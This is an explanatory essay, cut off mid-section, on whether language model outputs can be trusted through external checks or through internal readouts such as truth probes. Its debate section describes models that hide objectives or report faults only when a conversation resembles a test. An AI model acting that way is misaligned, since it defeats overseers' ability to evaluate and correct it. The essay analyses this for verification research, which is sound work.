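# Can language model reasoning be grounded in external checks instead of internal representations?

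## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each one according to probabilities it computes from the preceding text. People use these models to answer factual questions, write software and prove theorems, so they need grounds for believing the output. Those grounds could come from an *external check*, a procedure outside the model whose result does not depend on the model's judgement, such as a measurement, a test run or a proof checker. They could also come from an *internal readout*, any method that infers what a model represents or is doing from the numbers inside it. Researchers disagree about whether external checks are enough.

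### A claim about one function

Suppose a programmer gives a model a Java function named `abs` and asks whether it can ever return a negative number. The function returns its input *x* if *x* is zero or more, and −*x* otherwise. The model answers that the function can't, reasoning that it returns a non-negative input unchanged and flips the sign of a negative input, which makes it positive.

The answer is wrong for exactly one input, −2,147,483,648. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and runs from that value to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart, so flipping its sign overflows and returns the same negative number. Java's own `Math.abs` does the same. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, the proposal that added a safer version to the language, calls this "surprising, but true". The safer version stops with an error on that input.

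The programmer might want to check four different things. The most obvious is the *claim* that the function never returns a negative number. Running the function once on −2,147,483,648 refutes it, and anyone who distrusts the person who found that input can run it again. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026), a formal study of translation between programming languages and the languages used by automatic solvers, proves a general version of this. If an answer comes with a witness (an input that exhibits the behaviour in question), anyone can check the answer by replaying the witness, and they need to trust only the program that runs the code and a small piece of replay software.

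No single witness can show that something never happens. A test with a thousand random inputs has roughly a one in four million chance of including the bad one. A computer can try all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, but Java's 64-bit integers, which have the same defect, have too many values to try, so the claim needs a proof. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. It doesn't check whether the proven statement is the one somebody wanted to know about.

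Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its official guide uses an absolute-value function as the first example. Lecture notes titled *Program verification* give the full code, with the condition that the result must be at least zero, and the verifier can prove that condition for every possible input. The proof is correct because Dafny's integers have no upper or lower limit, so the value that breaks the Java function is an ordinary integer there. A model that translated the Java function into Dafny would therefore obtain a sound proof about a different function. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) separate the claim as its author states it, the artefact that a tool runs, and the verdict it returns. They point out that a passing check covers only the artefact. The *specification*, the precise statement of what a check tests, can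 also be too weak, as *Setup & Installation*, the opening of a Dafny tutorial, warns. For example, a function that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the condition that the result must be at least zero.

The next term is the *written argument*, meaning the reasons in the model's answer. A check on the argument tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In the Java example, the last step is wrong, because flipping the sign of a negative number always gives a positive number in ordinary arithmetic but not always in Java. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a verifier that rejects an argument at its first wrong step from a weaker one that is only guaranteed to reject wrong arguments as a whole. *VeryTrace* (2026) builds a step-by-step check by rewriting each step of a model's reasoning in a small formal language that marks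 it as a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, so that software can examine it. A verdict on the argument is separate from a verdict on the claim. For example, "Functions with this name give absolute values, so the result is never negative" is a poor argument in any language, but its conclusion is true in Dafny.

The programmer might also ask about the *computation*, the process that produced the answer. Perhaps the name `abs` appears beside the word "non-negative" in thousands of programming tutorials, and that association determined the answer while the case analysis contributed nothing. Neither running the function nor checking the argument line by line would reveal this. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that reasoning text can read as a series of logical steps without faithfully explaining the computation behind the answer. Renaming the function to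 `f` and asking again would give a hint without looking inside the model. An internal readout is meant to examine the process more directly.

The last term is *disposition*, which is how the model tends to behave in general, including whether it would output "never negative" even where that is false. In this case it did. To learn more, the programmer could collect several hundred functions, plant faults in half of them, and count how often the model approves a faulty one. The count would be good evidence of how the model handles similar functions, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when the user obviously hopes for a yes or when the conversation does not look like a test.

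### What there is to look at inside a model

Software first cuts a language model's input text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers then pass through many layers of simple processing units. The *weights* are the strengths of the connections between the units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The *activations* are the numbers that appear in the layers while the model processes a particular text. After training, the weights normally stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations change with the text, so the source code of `abs` produces different activations from a soup recipe.

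When researchers report that a model has *learned a representation* of something, they mean that training has produced a pattern in its activations that varies systematically with that thing, and usually also that later layers use the pattern. A representation can be useful and still partly wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Keyon Vafa and his co-workers trained on records of New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes through Manhattan, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and direct connections that do not exist, and the model proposed impossible routes when requests included closures and diversions.

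The simplest internal readout is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property. For the running example, they would collect many claims about functions, label each one true or false, record the activations as the model reads them, and train the classifier to predict the label. Then they would apply it to the claim about `abs`. This method requires someone to know the correct labels beforehand. A probe may also learn to work out the answer by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. Communications of the ACM describes how Charles Jin at MIT tested for this problem. He trained a language model on programs for a simulated robot and a probe to predict which way the robot was facing, then changed the meaning of the robot's commands to see whether the probe would follow the new meaning. It did not, which suggested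 that the language model, rather than the probe, was tracking the robot.

A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, whereas *sparse autoencoders* extract features without researchers specifying the concepts first. They address the problem that single units rarely match single concepts. The AI company Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares units to letters of the alphabet, which mostly carry meaning only in combination. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very long list of candidate *features*, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers then examine which texts activate a feature and name it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that the method found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, including one for "literally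 or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In the `abs` example, researchers would want to know whether any feature connected with integer overflow became active while the model processed the code.

Finding such a feature would not prove that it influenced the answer. Researchers test for influence with *interventions*, in which they strengthen, weaken or replace some activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the `abs` example, researchers could amplify the overflow feature, if one exists, and see whether the answer changed from "never" to "in one case".

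A *chain of thought* is the text that many current models write before their answer, working through a problem in what look like intermediate steps. Models that do this perform better on hard problems in mathematics and programming. In *tool use*, the model writes a request in an agreed format, other software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the text from which the model continues. In the system that Eigner and colleagues describe, the AI agent saves the code to be run, sends it to a program such as a proof checker, and stores the complete raw output beside the code. A model with access to Java could run `abs` on the lowest integer and receive a negative number back. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, distinguish tool calls and their results from the chain of thought because a tool call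 must mean something to a system outside the model, while the rest of the intermediate text need not mean anything.

### Two opposed positions

The first position is that nothing inside a model can be trusted until something outside confirms it. An early source is *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), in which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), proposed that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. He wanted the system to run the check so that people would not have to, which is different from requiring the check to be independent of the system. But his later examples are mostly external. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he lists a checkmate, a formally valid proof, a successful program run and a high reward in a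 simulated environment as things that can turn generation into discovery. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that users who need to trust a solution should base that trust on verifying the solution, not on how convincing the intermediate text looks.

The argument for this position is that an external check assumes little about the model. The input −2,147,483,648 is a counterexample to the claim about `abs` whether the model was careless, badly trained or deliberately deceptive, and it will still be one, without any new research, if next year's model makes the same claim. Internal readouts are less independent because the representations come from the same training as the answers. If training left a model with a false picture of Java integers, even a perfect readout would reproduce the error. A probe for truth also depends on labels that somebody established by other means, so on this view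 any authority an internal readout has comes from earlier external checks.

Those who hold the second position reply that external checks cover only outputs, while people who rely on a capable model are trusting something behind them. Amodei argues in a footnote that developers can and do look for deceit by interacting with a model, but that deceit itself makes outward behaviour unreliable. He compares the method to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this argument. One model might always report the faults it detects in a function, while another reports them only when the conversation resembles a test. If the second model recognises every test in any given finite series, the two records are identical, and no analysis of them can tell the models apart. The most natural way around this result is to observe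 the models' internal states as well.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) regard behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a model has some capability, or to put bounds on its bias or robustness, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. For that, they want evidence from inside the model. They concede that research on model internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself, so they defend the need for such evidence rather than its present quality.

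The two sides disagree most about claims that nobody has checked. One side relies only on external checks, so it does not count a claim as checked just because many of the model's earlier claims passed. The other side replies that people will act on unchecked claims anyway, and that they need to understand the model itself to know when doing so is justified.

### More claims than anyone can check

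That dispute has become practical because models now produce claims faster than people can check them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts at once, by the count of Eigner and colleagues, and only about 42 per cent of the main results had versions that a proof checker could read. A single proof can also be too long for a person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of about 17 million lines of code in November 2026. Other fields often have no check as strict as a proof checker. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds them better at producing ideas, figures and papers than at verifying them. It also cites evidence that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent merit than human ideas do when carried out.

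Checking a sample of a document's claims can miss the false ones, especially when the document is long. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka (2026) studied reviewers who can examine only a fixed number of claims in a growing document. In experiments on two fact-checking datasets, adding well-supported claims to a document with a fixed number of false ones made it more likely to pass and made a pass less informative. Suppose, for example, that a document contains ten claims, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random. The reviewer will miss both errors 22 per cent of the time. If the author adds ninety true claims and the reviewer still checks five, the figure rises to 90 per cent.

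Eigner and colleagues expect software to do most of the checking of such bulk output, if anyone checks it at all, and they expect AI agents to increasingly call that software. An agent that translated the Java function into Dafny would report a pass, and somebody would still have to notice that the translation had changed the integers.

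## Two meanings of grounding: being about the world, and being justified

People use the word *grounding* in two senses. Philosophers mostly mean *referential grounding*, the relation by which a word or an internal state is about something in the world. If an AI agent proves a theorem about Dafny's unlimited integers when the programmer asked about Java's 32-bit ones, the proof is about the wrong thing. Users who ask for a grounded answer usually want *warrant*, which is whatever entitles someone to believe a claim. They could not rely on a model's statement that Java's `abs` never returns a negative number, which is about the right function but false. The long argument over whether machines can mean anything is about reference and has little bearing on warrant.

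### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) recounts the most influential statement of the doubt, John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a detailed manual in a language he could read. When Chinese characters are passed in, he follows the manual to arrange other characters and passes those out. A native speaker outside would think the answers came from someone who knows Chinese, yet Searle understands none of them. He concluded that a computer has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (what the symbols stand for).

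Havlík replies that neural networks now recognise images and write text, abilities that Searle had tied to the biology of the brain. This is a weak reply to the Chinese room thought experiment, which assumes perfect performance from the start. Havlík also argues that even mechanical rule-following requires a system to identify each symbol, and counts this as minimal semantic content. But a system can identify the character for "tree" correctly every time without connecting it to trees.

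Stevan Harnad (1990) set aside the question of understanding and asked only how symbols in a machine could have meaning of their own, without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner can go from one string of characters to another indefinitely without reaching anything outside the dictionary. Harnad was more hopeful than Searle and proposed tying symbols to sensory representations, which he thought neural networks might be able to supply.

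Language models compute with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of hand-written symbols, but they learn from text, so the same worry applies to them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the worry its best-known form in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never connected the word "coconut" to an actual coconut. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their stronger version of the story the castaways never notice the switch. The intuition remains that the messages seem to mean something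 only because the castaways read them that way.

### Five relations under one name

Part of the confusion comes from the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five relations that researchers have called grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with the word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The word and a stored image of a dog |
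| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | Two people settle that they mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of knowledge | The word and a database of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding can answer Harnad's problem. Something has to make a stored image of a dog an image *of* dogs, and database entries also need something that makes them about the world. Relations between words have the further problem that indefinitely many networks of words could be internally coherent, so something has to pick out the one that fits our world. Communication can't supply the grounding either, because it presupposes that the speakers' words already mean something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees in ruling out the other kinds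 but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

The elimination also gives a reason to doubt that a camera or a robot body would be enough to ground a model's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network would form rich links between "football", kicking and the look of a pitch, but it would still be predicting recorded data, as a language model predicts text. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that logical words such as "and" and "or" may be an exception to the need for a link with the world. The meaning of these words lies entirely in their relations to other expressions, so a model that learned those relations might have all the grounding the words require.

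### The argument for reference

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, argues that language models can refer even without images or bodies. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
2. Training on text gives some of a model's states information about the world.
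3. Some training selects states because they carry such information.
4. So some states of some models are about the world, whatever a reader makes of the output.

The first premise comes from a family of theories about how minds represent anything. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but a representation must also be capable of error, and smoke can't be mistaken about fire. These theories explain error through function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their proponents generally think a thing's function is what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents because it has failed to perform that function.

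Some readers reject this premise outright. In a comment on a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their paper, Wojciech Kryszak observes that the states of any PID controller (such as the device that holds an oven at a set temperature) are also there because they guide successful behaviour, and that people judge the success in both cases. Defenders can probably accept the comparison, and would then be saying that reference requires fairly little and that simple devices may have it. This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's statement that representational content does not entail a mind or any understanding.

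The premise also implies that looking inside a model cannot settle whether its states refer to anything. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained chatbot. The copy would give the same answers, but on this account its states would refer to nothing, because no selection had shaped them. The two models would be internally identical, so no internal readout could tell them apart.

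The second premise seems sound. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it, because they learned of it from others whose knowledge leads back to the substance. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in that chain of testimony. They also cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed the language model GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical screen codes and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it had learned something of the structure of colour from text. A match in structure isn't enough for reference, however, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things, so the argument depends heavily on selection.

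### What training selects for

Most of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and concede that its standard of success lies within language. To find a standard outside language, they turn to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several outputs for the same prompt by criteria such as truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the facts, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this stage gives the language model a function that involves the world.

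But the procedure compares an answer with a prediction of what raters would prefer, not directly with the facts. This hardly matters for the capital of France. However, a rater who has never heard of integer overflow will probably prefer "`abs` never returns a negative number" to the correct but odd-looking answer, and training will then strengthen whatever states produced the false one.

Philosophers illustrate this difficulty with the frog, which snaps at any small dark moving thing. Evolution might have selected the frog's detector for finding flies or for finding small dark moving things, which in a pond are nearly always the same. The usual defence of the first answer is that eating flies kept frogs alive. Similarly, one could argue that developers ask for raters' preferences because raters are usually right. That defence works on topics where the raters knew the truth or looked it up.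 On other topics, training may have selected for whatever persuades them. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the topic and on how the model was trained, so it cannot support a general conclusion that language models refer. Training in which a program runs the model's code and rewards the result would make it clearer what was selected for, because the run returns the same number whatever a rater believes.

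Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to the picture of reference behind this exchange. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe representations as "hooking onto" things, which Rhee thinks suggests a single line from one word to one object. Nobody can inspect such a line, even in another person. People judge that a speaker is referring to Paris from how the speaker uses the word, tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepts corrections and returns to the topic later. Rhee calls the structured set of descriptions, inferences, memories and practices behind this a *referential profile*. On Rhee's account, human practice leaves traces of these profiles in text, and training turns the traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. This gives the model at most a derivative form of reference that passes through language.

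An advantage of Rhee's account is that reference can be a matter of degree, because a profile can be more or less complete. But a profile can't replace the causal chain, which Rhee keeps. A model's profile of Sherlock Holmes may be as rich as its profile of Napoleon, and only the history of the two names shows that Napoleon was a real person.

### Legal routes over an impossible map

Researchers can measure the ability to tell cases apart and to recognise the same thing again. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for worlds simple enough to describe completely, with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Their main case was the taxi experiment mentioned earlier, for which they reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments with compass directions. They took the start and end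 points of real taxi rides, generated turn-by-turn directions, and trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next direction. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, or random walks.

By the usual measures, the models had learned the city's layout. Nearly 100 per cent of their next-turn predictions were legal, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their internal states appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

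Vafa and colleagues use a game to show that making legal moves is poor evidence that a model has recovered the rules of its world. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks one at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of all positions. The paper proves that a model which always separates legal from illegal next moves has recovered the rules exactly. A model that is almost always right may not have, since two different positions can allow the same moves for many turns before their legal moves differ.

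The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. For two intersections, A and B, they listed the shortest sequences of directions that a driver could follow from A but not from B. *Boundary recall* is the share of those sequences that the model also accepts from A and rejects from B. Of the sequences that the model accepts from A and rejects from B, *boundary precision* is the share that a driver could in fact follow from A but not from B. The random disc-dropper scores zero on recall for every pair of positions. A further test uses two routes that end at the same intersection, after which the model should accept exactly the same continuations. A language model gives every sequence some probability, so the researchers had to choose a threshold for acceptance, and they varied it to see how much it affected the results.

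The taxi models did badly on these tests, as their imaginary flyovers and failures with detours would suggest. Models trained on the board game Othello, and existing large language models tested on logic puzzles, could also perform remarkably well at some tasks while being far from the true rules. The taxi models were trained only on directions, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current general-purpose model knows Manhattan. But they show that an internal readout can find the right location at each step even when the model's overall map is incoherent. Discovering the incoherence required an external check, which was to compare the model with the true street network.

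A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), examines how a model learns something new. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers repeatedly adapt such a model to small artificial datasets, each consistent with a proposed set of rules, and examine how it fills in unseen cases. If the model has absorbed the rules, its predictions should follow them. The researchers call this method an *inductive bias probe*, although it tests outputs and not activations. Models trained on planetary orbits, which obey Newton's laws, could predict the trajectories well and still fail to apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted them to other physics tasks.

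Both studies bear on the idea that predicting sequences can itself select for states that track the world. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière defend this idea only tentatively, and mainly for formally constrained domains such as board games, where a model may track the board because doing so helps it predict the next move. The taxi results fit a modest version of the idea, since training seems to have favoured states that follow the taxi's position well enough to get the next turn right, but not an accurate map of the city. These results don't refute reference, because a tourist map with an invented bridge is still a map of Manhattan. The bridge counts as a mistake only because the map is meant to represent Manhattan.

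### Why reference gives no warrant

As the invented bridge illustrates, a state must be about something before it can be wrong about it, so showing what a state is about doesn't show that it is right. For example, we can say the model was wrong about `abs` only if we take its claim to be about Java's integers and not Dafny's. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this separation. On their account, a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it refers, and an animal that constantly sees predators where there are none still represents predators.

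People can be justified in believing a model's output even if the output isn't intrinsically about anything. The digits on a pocket calculator presumably mean nothing apart from the people who read them, but those people are still justified in believing the sum. Similarly, someone who agrees with Searle that a model's output has only the meaning its readers give it can still trust a theorem from a model once a proof checker has accepted it. Conversely, being convinced that models refer to the world doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to believe their output.

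What does entitle a person to believe a model's claim? Philosophers have two main accounts of warrant, and they make different demands.

On the first view, a person needs access to reasons for a belief to be justified. A programmer is justified in believing that `abs` can return a negative number if they can follow the arithmetic of overflow or have seen the program print the number. A model's written argument can likewise justify a reader who checks each step in believing the answer, even if a different computation produced it, because the reader now has the reasons. This requirement is hard to meet when the argument is too long. Nobody can hold 17 million lines of proof in mind, so anyone who believes the theorem has to rely on reasons for trusting the checker and for thinking that the formal statement is the intended one.

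The second account comes from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how vision works. By this standard, a model's claim is justified if the process that produced it has a high rate of true answers. Neither a readable argument nor an inspection of the model's activations is strictly necessary.

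The difficulty is deciding which process to count. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about short Java functions. It gets 940 of 950 ordinary ones right but only 20 of the 50 that depend on extreme values. It is therefore right 96 per cent of the time on short functions overall, but 40 per cent of the time on extreme values, and the question about `abs` belongs to both groups. A programmer who knows only the first figure will trust the model's answer far too much. Epistemologists call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution.

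Laurence BonJour raised another objection in 1980. He imagined a clairvoyant whose visions are reliably true but who has no evidence that anyone could have such a power. Under Goldman's simple formula, the clairvoyant's beliefs are justified, which many people find hard to accept. An untested AI system that happened to be right about everything would be in a similar position, since its users could not tell it from one that was usually wrong.

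Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version of reliabilism that partly answers this worry. Their *Grounds for Trust* (2018) concerns computer simulations, which perform too many steps for any person to follow. They argue that scientists may trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, and they name four sources of support for its reliability: verification and validation of the program, robustness analysis of its results, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. For the claim about `abs`, a programmer could run the function on chosen inputs, rename it and reword the question to see whether the model's answer changes, look up how the model has done on extreme values before, and ask someone who knows Java's number types.

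Simulations are an imperfect analogy for language models. Scientists usually write down the equations a simulation is meant to solve and can compare the program with them, but there is no such specification of what a language model should compute when it answers a question about Java. A language model's reliability can also change with the wording of a request or, as in the case discussed earlier, when the model recognises a test.

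An external check eases the difficulty by changing the process behind the belief. A programmer who runs `abs` on −2,147,483,648 and sees a negative result no longer depends on the model's reliability with Java questions. The belief now comes from running the program, and the printed number is also a reason the programmer can point to, so the check satisfies both accounts. An internal readout might still justify believing a claim that nobody has checked, but it would need its own track record on claims whose truth people had settled in some other way.

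## Reading truth from activations

Before anyone can build such a track record, they have to decide whether a probe should report what the model represents or what is true. If a model represents Java's integers incorrectly, a probe that reports this representation accurately will give a false answer about Java. Researchers usually train truth probes on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. A good model gets these facts right, so the same labels describe both what it represents and what is true. The two differ when the model is mistaken, which is when a user most needs a warning.

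### When a pattern counts as a belief

A pattern of activations can vary with truth without affecting what the model does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern represents some property of a text. First, the pattern must carry *information* about the property, which researchers can show by training a probe that predicts the property on texts outside its training set. Second, the model must *use* that information. To test this, researchers would alter the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leave everything else in place, and see whether the model does its task worse. Third, it must be possible for the pattern to *misrepresent* the property. Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the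 room" to be ungrammatical, which a researcher explains by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent the wrong part of speech.

Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, so carrying information isn't enough to make error possible. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, gives the example of a person wearing prisms who reaches left for an object on the right, although their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless drops the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation by itself doesn't explain why a system fails.

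Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask more of a pattern before they will call it belief-like. Their four requirements all come in degrees:

- *Accuracy*: the pattern is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, rewordings get the same verdict, and the pattern also covers combinations such as "A and B".
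- *Uniformity*: one way of decoding the pattern works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the pattern, in the way it would rely on a belief, when it produces its output.

They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here, since anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published a probe for a *truth direction*, a line through the space of possible activations along which true and false statements separate. The probe seems to classify simple statements accurately without relying on their wording. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a second classifier trained only on the words did little better than guessing on most of the truth datasets.

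The probe also did very well on one test of uniformity. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation, where the wording-only classifier scored 0.49. It did poorly on coherence. When trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the probe scored 0.07 in a model with 13 billion weights. Guessing would score 0.5, so it classified nearly every statement wrongly. It would probably give opposite answers for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than seven". In a 70-billion-weight model, the probe scored 0.55.

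To test whether the model uses the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark edited the activations along it while the model judged statements. They could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this kind of evidence but think that use is hard to establish in general, because nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model turns beliefs into text. So the probe does well on accuracy and there is some evidence of use, but it is uniform only in some cases and was badly incoherent in the smaller model.

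### An attempt to do without labels

Marks and Tegmark needed labelled statements, and nobody can label a statement whose truth is unknown. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method starts from a yes-no question, such as "Can `abs` return a negative number?", and forms two texts, *x*⁺ with the answer "Yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record the activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers read as the probability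 that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term penalises uncertain answers, and a pair of 0.5s adds 0.25 to the loss. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

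The loss is also zero when the probe answers 0 and 1, so we can't tell from the loss which of the two texts is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, reading high outputs first as true and then as false, and kept the higher accuracy. They also described a way to choose between the two readings without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In the most affected model, the accuracy of the direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. Probes trained on one task often worked on another. Burns and colleagues suggested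 that an external source of truth might not be necessary.

Later tests undermined this hope. In tests they summarise in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein found that neither contrast-consistent search nor a labelled probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was robust on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had trained their probe on sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negations lowered the labelled probe's accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when its training data included some other negated sentences.

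Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss has no special connection with knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss using any feature that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for the even questions, and the reverse for the odd ones. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe only tracks letter counts. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

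The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the researchers ran experiments, mostly on a 70-billion-parameter model that judged whether film reviews were positive. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50 per cent, and many had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly. In another experiment, each text included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

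Both additions are artificial, but Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version in which the text only described Alice's general attitude. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to an implicit assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. For the question about `abs`, that difference might instead be what programming tutorials generally say.

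### Reworded statements and new subjects

Most recent tests report AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

A probe may fail on reworded statements because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model's activations no longer separate true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility by training new probes on the altered text. They took ten models from four families and altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or changing the word order to something like "A negative number, `abs` never returns". They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by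 its *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

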